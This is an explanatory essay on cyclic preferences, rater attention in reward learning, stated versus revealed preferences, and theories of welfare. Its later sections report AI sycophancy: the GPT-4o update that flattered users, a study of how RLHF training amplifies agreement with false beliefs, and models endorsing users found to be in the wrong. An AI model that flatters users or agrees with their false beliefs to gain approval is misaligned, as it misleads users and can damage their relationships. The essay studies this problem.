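The cards gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the size of the black sector, so a step of 25 cents was easy to see but a step of 1/24 in the chance was not. Tversky expected some students to ignore the small difference in odds between neighbouring gambles and choose the one with the larger prize, but to notice the large difference in odds between a and e and choose the one with better odds.

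Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a preliminary session. Tversky invited back the eight who took the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and also preferred e to a. Over five weekly sessions, each of these students chose between the two gambles in every pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember.

The first student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but e over a 85%. Six of the eight students had majority choices that formed a cycle, always in the predicted direction. By Tversky's statistical test, chance was an unlikely explanation for five of them.

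Because Tversky selected both the gambles and the students to produce cycles, the result shows that cycles can occur but not how often they do. Fewer students met the screening test when the spacing between the gambles changed. Among 36 other students, 13 met it with the original gambles, six when the steps in the odds were twice as large, and eight when the prizes were 10 cents apart.

### How sensible rules produce a cycle

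Tversky explains the cycles with a threshold. Suppose an employer cares most about intelligence but knows that IQ tests are unreliable, so she treats a gap of three points or less as a tie and hires the more experienced applicant. The first applicant has an IQ of 115 and seven years' experience, the second 117 and three years, and the third 120 and none. She prefers the first to the second and the second to the third because each has more experience than the next. But she prefers the third to the first because a gap of five points is too large to ignore.

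Tversky also describes a car buyer who, like the renter comparing three flats, accepts every small price increase but not the total. The buyer adds extras one at a time to a 2,089-dollar car until it costs 2,593 dollars, and would then prefer the basic model.

Cycles don't require ignoring anything. Suppose a person compares options x and y one attribute at a time, converts each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and prefers x if the total is positive:

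$$\sum_i \phi_i\big(u_i(x) - u_i(y)\big) > 0$$

Here u_i is an option's value on attribute i, and φ_i determines how much a difference on that attribute counts. If every φ_i multiplies the difference by a constant, the sum equals a score for x minus a score for y, and a single reward can represent the person's preferences. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, this is the only case in which cycles are impossible. For example, if a difference of 20 on one attribute counts for less than twice a difference of 10, some set of options will produce a cycle.

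*Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (May, 1954) had already predicted cycles when people judge options by several criteria. *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (Bar-Hillel and Margalit, 1988) describes May's informal experiment, in which 62 college students compared three imaginary marriage partners.

| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
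| A | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| B | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| C | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

A is better than B on intelligence and wealth, B is better than C on intelligence and looks, and C is better than A on looks and wealth. Someone who chooses the candidate who is better on most criteria will therefore prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the same kind of cycle the three raters had with the soups. Seventeen students had this cycle and none had the reverse one. May took this as evidence that the seventeen were following the majority of the criteria. Of the other 45 students, 21 ranked the candidates by intelligence.

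The 17 cycles could also have arisen if each student compared each pair on a single criterion chosen at random. She would then have a two-in-three chance of picking the candidate who is better on most criteria, so she would complete May's cycle with probability (2/3)³, or about 30%, and the reverse cycle with probability of about 4%. Among 62 students, that would give about 18 cycles in one direction and two in the other, which is close to what May found. We therefore can't tell from one round of choices whether a student follows a settled rule or keeps switching criteria.

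### Cycles or changes of mind?

Changing focus could also explain Tversky's results. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give the example of an academic adviser who always meets a student at the nearest of three places. On Mondays she teaches near the alumni centre, on Wednesdays near the library and on Fridays near the coffee shop. Over a term, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle, although her ranking is consistent on any given day.

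Switching of this kind has a limit. If a person has a consistent ranking at every moment, at most two of the three preferences in a cycle can hold at once, so

$$P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) + P(C \succ A) \le 2$$

The adviser's three shares add up to exactly 2. A colleague who chose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and C over A 30% would exceed the limit, even though their majority choices form no cycle.

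A transitive ranking of five gambles can satisfy at most four of the five preferences in a cycle. The shares of Tversky's first student add up to 4.10, over the limit of 4, but with 20 choices per pair, so small an excess could easily occur by chance. Regenwetter and colleagues applied the three-option limit to all eight students. Six exceeded it, but only one by a statistically significant amount.

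They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using Tversky's gambles at modern prices and two new sets of gambles. Only two of the 54 sets of choices significantly exceeded the limit, about as many as chance would produce, and both came from the same student. In simulations, their test detected 77% of randomly generated patterns that exceeded the limit, so it would probably have found large violations if they were common.

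Passing the test doesn't prove that people switch between rankings. Someone with a permanent cycle who pressed the wrong button a third of the time would produce exactly the adviser's percentages. A low number of cycles is also weak evidence for stable preferences, because people who choose by some random procedures will still look consistent most of the time (Rubinstein and Segal, 2012).

Later experiments have not settled the dispute. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed sets of lotteries in which each lottery is likely to pay more than the next, and the last is likely to pay more than the first. They found that cycles could be the most common pattern of choices, even after they allowed for people switching between consistent rankings. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum replied that such switching, combined with occasional errors, could explain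 their data.

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) used the time people took to choose. People usually decide slowly when two options are close, which is also when they make the most errors. If cycles came from errors, most should include at least one slow choice. In one earlier data set, each person's majority choices formed about 20 of 95 possible cycles on average, and in 54% of these cycles every choice was fast. In another data set, every choice was fast in 90% of the cycles.

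Those counts are better evidence against errors than against switching, since the adviser could pick the nearest building quickly every day. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues therefore developed a stricter method that uses both response times and how often people choose each option. They prove that no mixture of consistent rankings and noise can produce the cycles it identifies, and they found a substantial number of these cycles in both data sets. The proof assumes that people choose faster when their preference is stronger. The most common cycles were like the car buyer's, in which people made a series of small trade-offs but reversed them when they saw the total.

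### The money pump

Suppose someone does have a stable cycle, and prefers c to e, a to c and e to a. The standard argument that this is irrational is the money pump. She starts with gamble e and would pay 10 cents each time to swap her gamble for one she prefers.

1. A dealer offers her c in exchange for e and 10 cents. She prefers c, so she accepts.
2. The dealer offers her a in exchange for c and 10 cents. She prefers a, so she accepts.
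3. The dealer offers her e in exchange for a and 10 cents. She prefers e, so she accepts.

She now has the gamble she started with and 30 cents less. After six rounds she has paid $1.80, nearly all of e's expected value of $1.83.

One reply is that she could foresee this and refuse to take back any gamble she has given up. That rule stops the loss, but it lets the dealer decide which gamble she ends up with. If the dealer first asks her to choose between two of the gambles and then offers the third in exchange for the one she chose, she always ends up with the third.

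Tversky had a different reason to doubt that the students' cycles were irrational. Weighing every attribute of every option takes effort, and ignoring differences below a threshold usually gives nearly the same answer. This shortcut fails badly only when someone arranges the options to exploit it, as Tversky had done.

Training a language model could exploit it too. Suppose raters overlook small losses of accuracy, and each new version of the model writes a little more pleasantly and a little less accurately than the one before. Raters who compare only consecutive versions will approve every step, even if they would prefer the first version to the last.

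Bar-Hillel and Margalit give a stronger reply, which applies when the value of an option depends on which option it competes with. Suppose runner A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 65% of the time. A gambler who wants to win her bet should back A against B, B against C, and C against A. If she has backed A against B, nobody can sell her a switch to C, because C isn't in the race. She might pay to change the race as well as the bet, but she will stop once she has backed C against A, because that bet has the best chance of winning.

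Regret can have a similar effect. Suppose each of three gambles pays $100, $200 or $300, depending on which of three equally likely events happens.

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| B | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| C | 200 | 300 | 100 |

If she chooses A over B, she has two chances of ending up $100 ahead of B and one chance of ending up $200 behind it. Someone who gives less weight to one difference of $200 than to two differences of $100 will choose A over B, and by the same reasoning B over C and C over A. *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (Baumann, 2022) also argues that choice is essentially comparative and that some cycles are rational.

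This defence is less convincing when people care mainly about what they get. Bar-Hillel and Margalit discuss a diner who picks whichever of two pies is more likely to be tastier, which can also produce a cycle. They accept that the diner may choose that way, but they find it psychologically unrealistic, because the pleasure of eating a pie depends mostly on that pie. A chatbot's answer is more like a pie than a bet, because the user usually sees only one answer, while the rater sees both. A preference that depends on the rejected answer may therefore not matter to the user.

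In *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, Nurmi defends cycles like those May found. Someone might compare three universities on research, teaching and outside impact, regard these criteria as about equally important, and prefer from each pair the university that is better on two of them. This is reasonable if the person knows only how the universities rank on each criterion. But people can often say how much research they would give up for better teaching, and Bar-Hillel and Margalit note that they are more willing to make such trade-offs once they notice a cycle. Most of Tversky's students said that people's preferences should not be cyclic, and some found it hard to believe that their own were.

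### When raters notice some differences more than others

Limited attention can produce related problems even if a rater has one consistent ranking. *An Example of a Choice Cycle due to Costly Information Processing* (1990) showed that the cost of processing information can lead an otherwise ideal chooser into a cycle. In Xing's model of how limited attention affects reward learning, the log-odds that a rater prefers answer y to answer z are

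$$\ell(y,z) = \eta(y,z) + \beta(y,z)\,\big[R^*(y) - R^*(z)\big]$$

R* is the considered reward, the value the rater would give an answer after taking in everything relevant. The number β measures how much attention the rater pays to the difference between these two answers, and η covers habits such as favouring the first answer on the screen. If β is the same for every pair and η is zero, the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly. If β varies between pairs, there may be no set of rewards that fits.

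Suppose a user asks how to take a medicine. Answer A is the best but long. B and C are short and have the same layout, so an error in C stands out when the two appear side by side. Raters only skim A, so they barely notice how much better it is than B or C. The considered rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and η is zero. With the attention levels in the table, these rewards produce the shares in Xing's earlier example, which no Bradley–Terry rewards can reproduce.

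| Pair | Considered gap | Attention β | Log-odds | Share preferring the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

In every pair, the majority prefers the better answer. But the best-fitting rewards are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the reward model ranks B above A, even though A is better. B has a higher Borda score because almost everyone notices that it is better than C. It wins 64% of its comparisons, while A wins 60%.

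Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't fix this. Xing proves that for any choice of considered rewards, some combination of attention and habits would produce exactly the same shares. A share close to 50% could mean that two answers are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way that few raters notice. Low attention also makes labels less informative. When attention is low, halving it roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to tell which answer is better.

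Rewards that fit the choices perfectly can also be misleading. If raters consistently favour a familiar format, a reward model can learn that habit without any cycle appearing in their choices. Xing suggests that response times and eye movements could provide information that the choices lack.

Unequal attention cannot by itself explain Tversky's majority cycles. If η is zero, every majority follows the considered ranking, however inattentive people are. A majority cycle requires something more, such as a habit of taking the larger prize when the odds look alike.

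### Several orderings in one language model

The cycles in language models' choices could come from random variation around a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, published in September 2026, tested this explanation. The researchers had seven models compare 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. They repeated each comparison in four wordings and both orders, with random labels for the options.

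If a model had one ranking and its choices varied only by chance, its preference between two options should be stronger the further apart they are in that ranking. If it picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. Nearly all the models failed this test on nearly all the tasks. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. The failures persisted when the researchers looked at each wording and order separately.

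The researchers then fitted a mixture of rankings. For each choice, the model draws a ranking at random, then either follows a Bradley–Terry model for that ranking or picks an option at random. The table gives the effective number of rankings for three of the language models. This number is 2 when two rankings are equally common and close to 1 when one ranking dominates.

| Language model | Runaway car | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
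|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The number was 2.57 for human answers to the runaway-car question. The researchers suggest that language models absorb incompatible values from the many people who wrote their training text and judged the models' answers.

That explanation is plausible for jokes and moral dilemmas, but it can't account for every result. Cities have only one correct ranking by population, yet OLMo 3 7B had 4.86 effective rankings, which must reflect different patterns of error. The exact number of rankings is also uncertain when it is high, because the method became less reliable with five rankings in tests on synthetic data. And even when a mixture of rankings predicts choices well, the choices could still come from a threshold rule like the one Tversky's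 students used, which the researchers did not test.

### Telling error, switching and stable cycles apart

A developer can learn more by asking the same rater about all three pairs in one sitting and repeating this on other days. The table shows the expected results in three simple cases. In the first, the rater has the ranking A, B, C and picks the wrong answer 10% of the time. In the second, she has one of the adviser's three rankings each day and makes no errors. In the third, she has a stable cycle and makes errors 10% of the time.

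| Case | A over B | B over C | C over A | Sittings with a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking with errors | 90% | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| A different ranking each day | 67% | 67% | 67% | 0% |
| A stable cycle with errors | 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% |

The pattern within each sitting matters because different kinds of rater can produce the same overall shares. If the error rate in the third case were one third, the shares would all be 67%, as they are for the rater who switches, but a third of the sittings would contain a cycle. A rater who changes focus between comparisons can also produce cycles within a single sitting. The developer then needs other evidence, such as response times or the rater's own account of her choices.

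Raters should make fewer errors when they have more time or when someone points out what they missed. The reward model should then resolve the conflict with a single ranking, and the developer should correct the labels where possible, because averaging won't remove errors that most raters share.

If a rater's choices switch, the developer should look for what else changes with them. The adviser's preferences are easy to predict from where she is teaching, so a reward model that receives her location as input needs only one number per meeting place in each situation. If the cause is unknown, a set of reward models can preserve the different rankings, or the chatbot can ask what matters to the user today. Averaging the rankings would leave the adviser's three meeting places tied, although she has a clear favourite every day.

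If a rater's cycle is stable, the developer can show her all three answers together and ask her to explain her choices. In Tversky's second experiment, students compared college applicants, and one of them said on seeing the cycle, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." But when Tversky explained the threshold rule, the same student called it a reasonable way to choose. If the rater revises a choice, the developer should use the revised ranking. If she stands by the cycle, a preference model can record it, but her reasons may be a better guide to choosing an answer than her votes. For example, if she says she ignores small differences in accuracy, the developer has a reason to measure accuracy separately.

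Asking raters to score each answer separately prevents cycles, because numbers always form a ranking. It may also make raters less sensitive to irrelevant features. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested language models as judges by making the losing answer more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges changed their preference about 35% of the time when they compared two answers, but only 9% of the time when they scored each answer separately. However, raters who give separate scores may use the scale differently and miss subtle differences that a direct comparison would reveal, and their scores can hide a cycle that they would defend.

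## Twitter's feed, a lottery experiment, and what people say and choose

A person's choices can also conflict with what they say they want, and two experiments seem to support opposite answers about which a developer should trust. In an audit of Twitter, a ranking based on users' behaviour selected political posts that users said they didn't want. In an experiment with lotteries, an AI agent predicted people's decisions better from their past choices than from instructions they had written for it.

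### Twitter's ranking

In 2023 Twitter, now called X, ranked posts by how likely each user was to engage with them. Its algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this ranking gave people what they wanted to see.

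Over two weeks in February 2023, 806 US users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. People choose whom to follow, so comparing the two sets of tweets separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of that choice. Participants then read all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see more like it and judged the author's emotions and their own. They also judged how partisan and hostile the political tweets were.

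The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger that authors expressed | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger that readers felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness that readers felt | +0.12 |
| Readers' opinion of their own out-group | −0.17 |
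| Wanting more such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wanting more such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of −0.18 would put the average political tweet from Twitter's ranking at about the 43rd percentile of political tweets in the chronological feed. The gap is modest, and users slightly preferred Twitter's selection across all subjects, so engagement was a poor guide mainly for politics. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so a company that measured only time would not have noticed the problem.

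Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences by keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the twenty or so they had rated. This feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side.

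In a variant of this feed, the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those without hostility. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. The tie-break relied on a value that users hadn't stated. A real platform could also choose from far more than twenty tweets, and might find civil posts from the other side that users would welcome.

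### A user in two parts

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how a platform can fail its users even if its only goal is their welfare. It compares the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips and refills the bowl. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl out of reach.

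In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each post, the impulsive side wants another with probability p, and the user then carries on without thinking. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. The reflective side gets an average value of v from each post until it has had enough, and after each post it stays interested with probability q. Every post also costs the user W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. Her expected benefit from a visit, S, and the expected number of posts she reads, T, are

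$$S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit that the reflective side wants. The second covers the part when only impulse keeps her scrolling. The reflective side also decides whether she visits, and she stays away if S is negative. The table gives examples with W set to 1.

| Content | p | q | v | Posts read | Benefit |
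|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to stop reading | 5/6 | 0.8 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Harder to stop reading, and more valuable | 1/2 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 6 | 6 |

In the second and third rows the user reads ten posts, twice as many as at the start. Her benefit doubles in one row and disappears in the other, but a platform that measures only the length of visits would record the same improvement in both. If the platform raised p a little further, to 0.85, S would fall below zero and she would quit the platform. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why heavy users sometimes delete their accounts without warning. The last row shows that content that appeals to impulse can also be more valuable to the reflective side, so a platform shouldn't simply avoid it.

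Kleinberg and colleagues assume, without arguing for it, that the reflective side's preferences are the user's actual preferences. This assumption is natural for potato chips but less so for Twitter, where people's considered answers included a wish to see less of their opponents. In their model, the reflective side decides whether to visit, so whether a user returns is a better measure of her welfare than how long she stays.

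### Predicting choices between lotteries

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) asked 267 US adults to make 13 choices, each between two lotteries. Each person then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their earlier choices as they wrote. Their bonus could depend on the agent's decisions, so they had a reason to write carefully. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves.

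The researchers gave copies of Claude Opus 4.5 different information about each person and measured how many of the new choices each copy predicted.

| What the agent received | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's first 13 choices | 74% |

The difference between 74% and 71% is less than half a choice per person, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. It looks larger when both are compared with the agent's predictions without any information, because the choices added nine percentage points and the instructions only six. Two past choices were enough to match the instructions, as long as those choices didn't come from the easiest questions.

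Ellis and Huang think the main reason is that people describe their preferences badly. Claude wrote instructions from the same choices that people could see, and they did about as well as the choices themselves. Claude's instructions were also over six times as long as the average person's. When GPT-5.4 wrote the instructions instead, they did no better than people's.

The instructions and the choices were both least accurate for people whose choices departed most from expected utility theory. One such departure is preferring a sure prize to a gamble on a larger one, but switching to the larger prize when the chances of winning each shrink by the same factor. Each additional departure of this kind was associated with a drop in accuracy of about four points for the instructions and under three for the choices. Someone who weighs certainty differently in different situations has more to explain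 in writing than someone who follows a simple rule.

The results also varied from person to person. Choices were the better predictor for 46% of people, instructions were better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Ellis and Huang also asked people which agent should act for them. Among those for whom it mattered, 56% picked the more accurate agent, which was not clearly better than guessing.

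None of this shows that choices should count for more than instructions. The experiment measures success by later choices, so anyone who writes down a resolution and then breaks it counts as having described their preferences badly. The man who wants to be asleep by eleven usually starts another episode at half past ten, and an agent that has watched him for a month will predict this correctly. By the experiment's measure, an agent that turns the television off as he instructed will be wrong on most nights, though he may be grateful to it in the morning. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when their statements and choices differ for reasons like impatience.

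The Twitter audit instead judged a ranking by what people said about the posts, so the two results are compatible. Past choices can best predict future choices even if statements are better for predicting what people will say they value.

A developer can give an agent both a user's instructions and her past choices, but the agent then has to resolve any conflict between them. When Ellis and Huang did this, the instructions and past choices pointed to different lotteries in about a quarter of cases. In those cases, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang suggest that Anthropic's training puts more weight on stated goals, though the two models differ in many other ways. A user who switched models would get different decisions even if her preferences stayed the same.

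### Approval ratings and GPT-4o

Chatbot developers also learn from behaviour, such as users' clicks on the thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

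OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including some to the chatbot's memory, had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Because the changes were introduced together, this account doesn't establish how much of the problem came from the ratings.

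User approval also affected the decision to release the model. A small number of users had tried it and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release and decided to release the model based on the users' response. It later called this "the wrong call". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

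Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* how training can turn a mild bias into a strong one. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model initially agrees with it 20% of the time and corrects it otherwise. If 62% of raters prefer the reply that agrees, perhaps because some miss the error, a Bradley–Terry model gives that reply a reward about 0.5 higher than the correction. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.5β), so the model agrees 29% of the time when β is 1, 75% when β is 5, and 97% when β is 10.

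More generally, they prove that training increases agreement when agreement goes together with high rewards among the answers the model would have given before training. When training pressure is weak, this depends on whether agreeable answers have a higher average reward than corrections. Under strong pressure, a few agreeable answers with extremely high rewards can be enough to increase agreement, even if corrections score better on average. Training can't amplify agreement with the false belief if the model never agreed with it before training.

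They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with a false belief, just large enough to stop agreement from increasing. In the example, a penalty of 0.5 would keep agreement at 20%. The developer has to know which beliefs are false. This is feasible for arithmetic but much harder when someone asks whether they were right to stop speaking to their sister.

### Whether people prefer flattery

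In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave 11 language models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models still endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases on average.

In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their past with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher in quality, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

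The comparison chatbot disapproved of what people had done, so these ratings could reflect a dislike of criticism as much as a taste for flattery. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral chatbot that presented several perspectives without taking sides. In their study, 500 people talked briefly with unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

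Ibrahim and colleagues' results show another gap between what people say and what they choose. A separate group, asked what they wanted when seeking advice, said that feeling understood and validated mattered much more from someone close to them than from an AI system. For practical information, they had no clear preference between the two. Yet among people who could try the chatbots, feeling understood helped determine which one they picked.

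To see how this affects people over time, the researchers assigned 1,364 adults to one of the three chatbots or to none. Those with a chatbot were to discuss personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They spent no less time with other people, and their general mood was no worse. The harm was small, and three weeks is too short to tell whether it would grow. The researchers had also chosen topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

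A developer who trained on the majority's choice would give everyone the sycophantic style, including the 45% who picked another. Letting people choose their style would preserve the minority's preference, but most people would still get the sycophantic one.

These results don't fit the model of the impulsive scroller very well. In that model, a user's return is a sign that their reflective side approves. But Cheng and colleagues found that people wanted to return to the chatbot that had made them less willing to repair a relationship. Many described it as objective or fair, so the problem may be what they believed about the advice rather than a loss of self-control.

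### Choosing something and being attracted to it

Philosophers who think that a person's welfare depends on getting what she wants must specify which wants count. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes two senses of "desire". In the behavioural sense, a person wants whatever she is disposed to try to get, so what she freely chooses is by definition what she wanted most. In the other sense, she wants something only if it attracts her, meaning that she finds the prospect appealing and feels some enthusiasm for it. Suppose someone longs to go for a walk but reluctantly visits a depressed friend instead. He wants to make the visit in the behavioural sense, but only the walk attracts him.

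Heathwood argues that only desires of attraction matter for welfare. He borrows a case from the philosopher Warren Quinn, in which a man is disposed to turn on every radio he sees, though he doesn't enjoy it or care about the sound. Turning on another radio does him no good. A person who scrolls through her feed without interest may be in a similar position, and if so, her clicks aren't evidence that the posts benefit her.

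What attracts a user can differ from what he prefers on reflection, as another of Heathwood's cases shows. A smoker resolves to quit and spends a month fighting constant cravings. He never smokes, so in the behavioural sense he always does what he most wants. But cigarettes attract him and abstaining doesn't, so Heathwood concludes that he has a bad month. Kleinberg and colleagues would count the smoker's resolution as his actual preference, while Heathwood counts the craving. Heathwood can still say that quitting is good for the smoker overall, because a longer life will contain many more things that attract him.

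The same reasoning applies to flattery. People who enjoy feeling understood are attracted to it, so under Heathwood's theory their preference isn't a mere habit. But what they will want later also counts. If a woman would love to be on good terms with her sister again, a chatbot that talks her out of apologising may do her more harm than the conversation did her good, and a thumbs-up at the end of the conversation can't measure that harm.

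Heathwood considers a being that pursues goals without any enthusiasm, such as one that plays chess to win but doesn't mind losing. He accepts that winning does it no good. This is plausible for a chess computer but harder to accept for a severely depressed woman who takes her daughter to school every day although nothing appeals to her. It still seems to matter to her that she manages it.

Heathwood admits that attraction is also harder to measure than choice, but points out that being easy to measure doesn't make a theory of welfare true. Pairwise comparisons are especially weak evidence of attraction. A paid rater who picks the more harmless of two replies to a stranger may not be attracted to either. A developer could ask users how much they looked forward to a conversation or were glad of it afterwards, but that relies on what people say.

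### What an informed person would want

If people like flattering advice because they think it is objective, they might want something different if they knew better. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind all the relevant facts, without pressure from anyone else. Someone who wants a chatbot's approval might lose that desire after reflecting that the chatbot would probably have taken her sister's side if her sister had asked.

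Peter Railton proposed a different test in 1986. He imagined a version of the person who knows everything relevant and makes no errors of reasoning, and asked what this better-informed self would want the actual person to want. This can differ from what the better-informed self wants for herself, because the two selves have different needs. For example, a fully informed traveller doesn't need a map, but she would want her uninformed self to carry one.

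The main objection is that idealising replaces a person's own desires with someone else's. Suppose a man loves pop songs, but if he had heard all the music in the world, he would find them dull and want his actual self to listen to string quartets. If he doesn't enjoy quartets, it is hard to see how playing them to him improves his life. Vivid information can also destroy harmless desires. A person who kept in mind exactly what happens to food after she swallows it might stop enjoying dinner with friends, and she would be no better off.

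Railton wrote that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" if that good could fail to engage the person. But he required only that it would engage the person if he were rational and aware, and the man who loves pop songs may never meet that condition. Heathwood uses Railton's remark to support his own view that a person's good must attract him as he actually is.

David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who bases welfare on desires should idealise them at all. Cleaning a thermometer makes it more accurate because the temperature doesn't depend on the thermometer. But if something is good for a person only because she wants it, there is no separate fact that her informed desires could reflect more accurately. The best reply is that people want to avoid mistakes. Harsanyi's patient with pneumonia asks for the wrong medicine because he wants to get well, so correcting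 his belief serves a desire he already has. That reply justifies correcting a mistake about means, but not giving the man who loves pop songs a new taste in music.

A further problem for developers is that nobody can observe what users would want if they knew more. A company that trained a chatbot on its own estimate of this could describe almost any override of users' choices as respect for their real wishes. Telling users the missing fact and letting them choose again would be safer, since any change of mind would then be their own.

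Information doesn't always have the intended effect, though. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI system and others that it came from a person. The AI label lowered participants' trust in the reply but didn't reduce the effect of flattery on their judgment. Other conflicts remain however much a person reflects. The man with the television may know exactly how his late nights affect him and still want both the sleep and the next episode.

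## Deciding whether to have a child and leaving desires unresolved

The man with the television thinks he ought to be asleep by eleven, even on nights when he isn't. Some people have no such judgment about which of their conflicting desires to act on. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to have a child. She wants to care for someone from the beginning of their life, to have family dinners and to find out what her child would be like. She also wants to sleep through the night and travel on a whim, and she worries that the child might not be happy. After years of thought, she judges neither choice to be better.

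Feldman and Hazlett, in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, discuss a case like that of the woman deciding whether to have a child, and conclude that she need not have made any mistake. They call a person ambivalent if she wants something to happen, also wants it not to happen, and doesn't judge either outcome better. A recovering addict who craves a drug but thinks it best to abstain isn't ambivalent in this sense, and neither is someone who doesn't care either way. Acting doesn't end ambivalence on this definition. If the woman lets a coin decide, she will still have no view about which choice was better.

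### Why both desires can be fitting

An attitude is fitting when it suits its object, as fear suits danger. Feldman and Hazlett argue that contrary desires can both be fitting, in these steps:

1. Something can be good in one way and bad in another. Having a child would bring the woman joy and cost her freedom.
2. If having a child is bad in some way, not having one is good in that way.
3. It is fitting to want whatever is good in some way.
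4. It is therefore fitting for her to want a child and fitting for her to want not to have one.

Beliefs differ from desires because a claim cannot be true in one way and false in another. It can therefore never be correct to believe both that it is raining and that it isn't.

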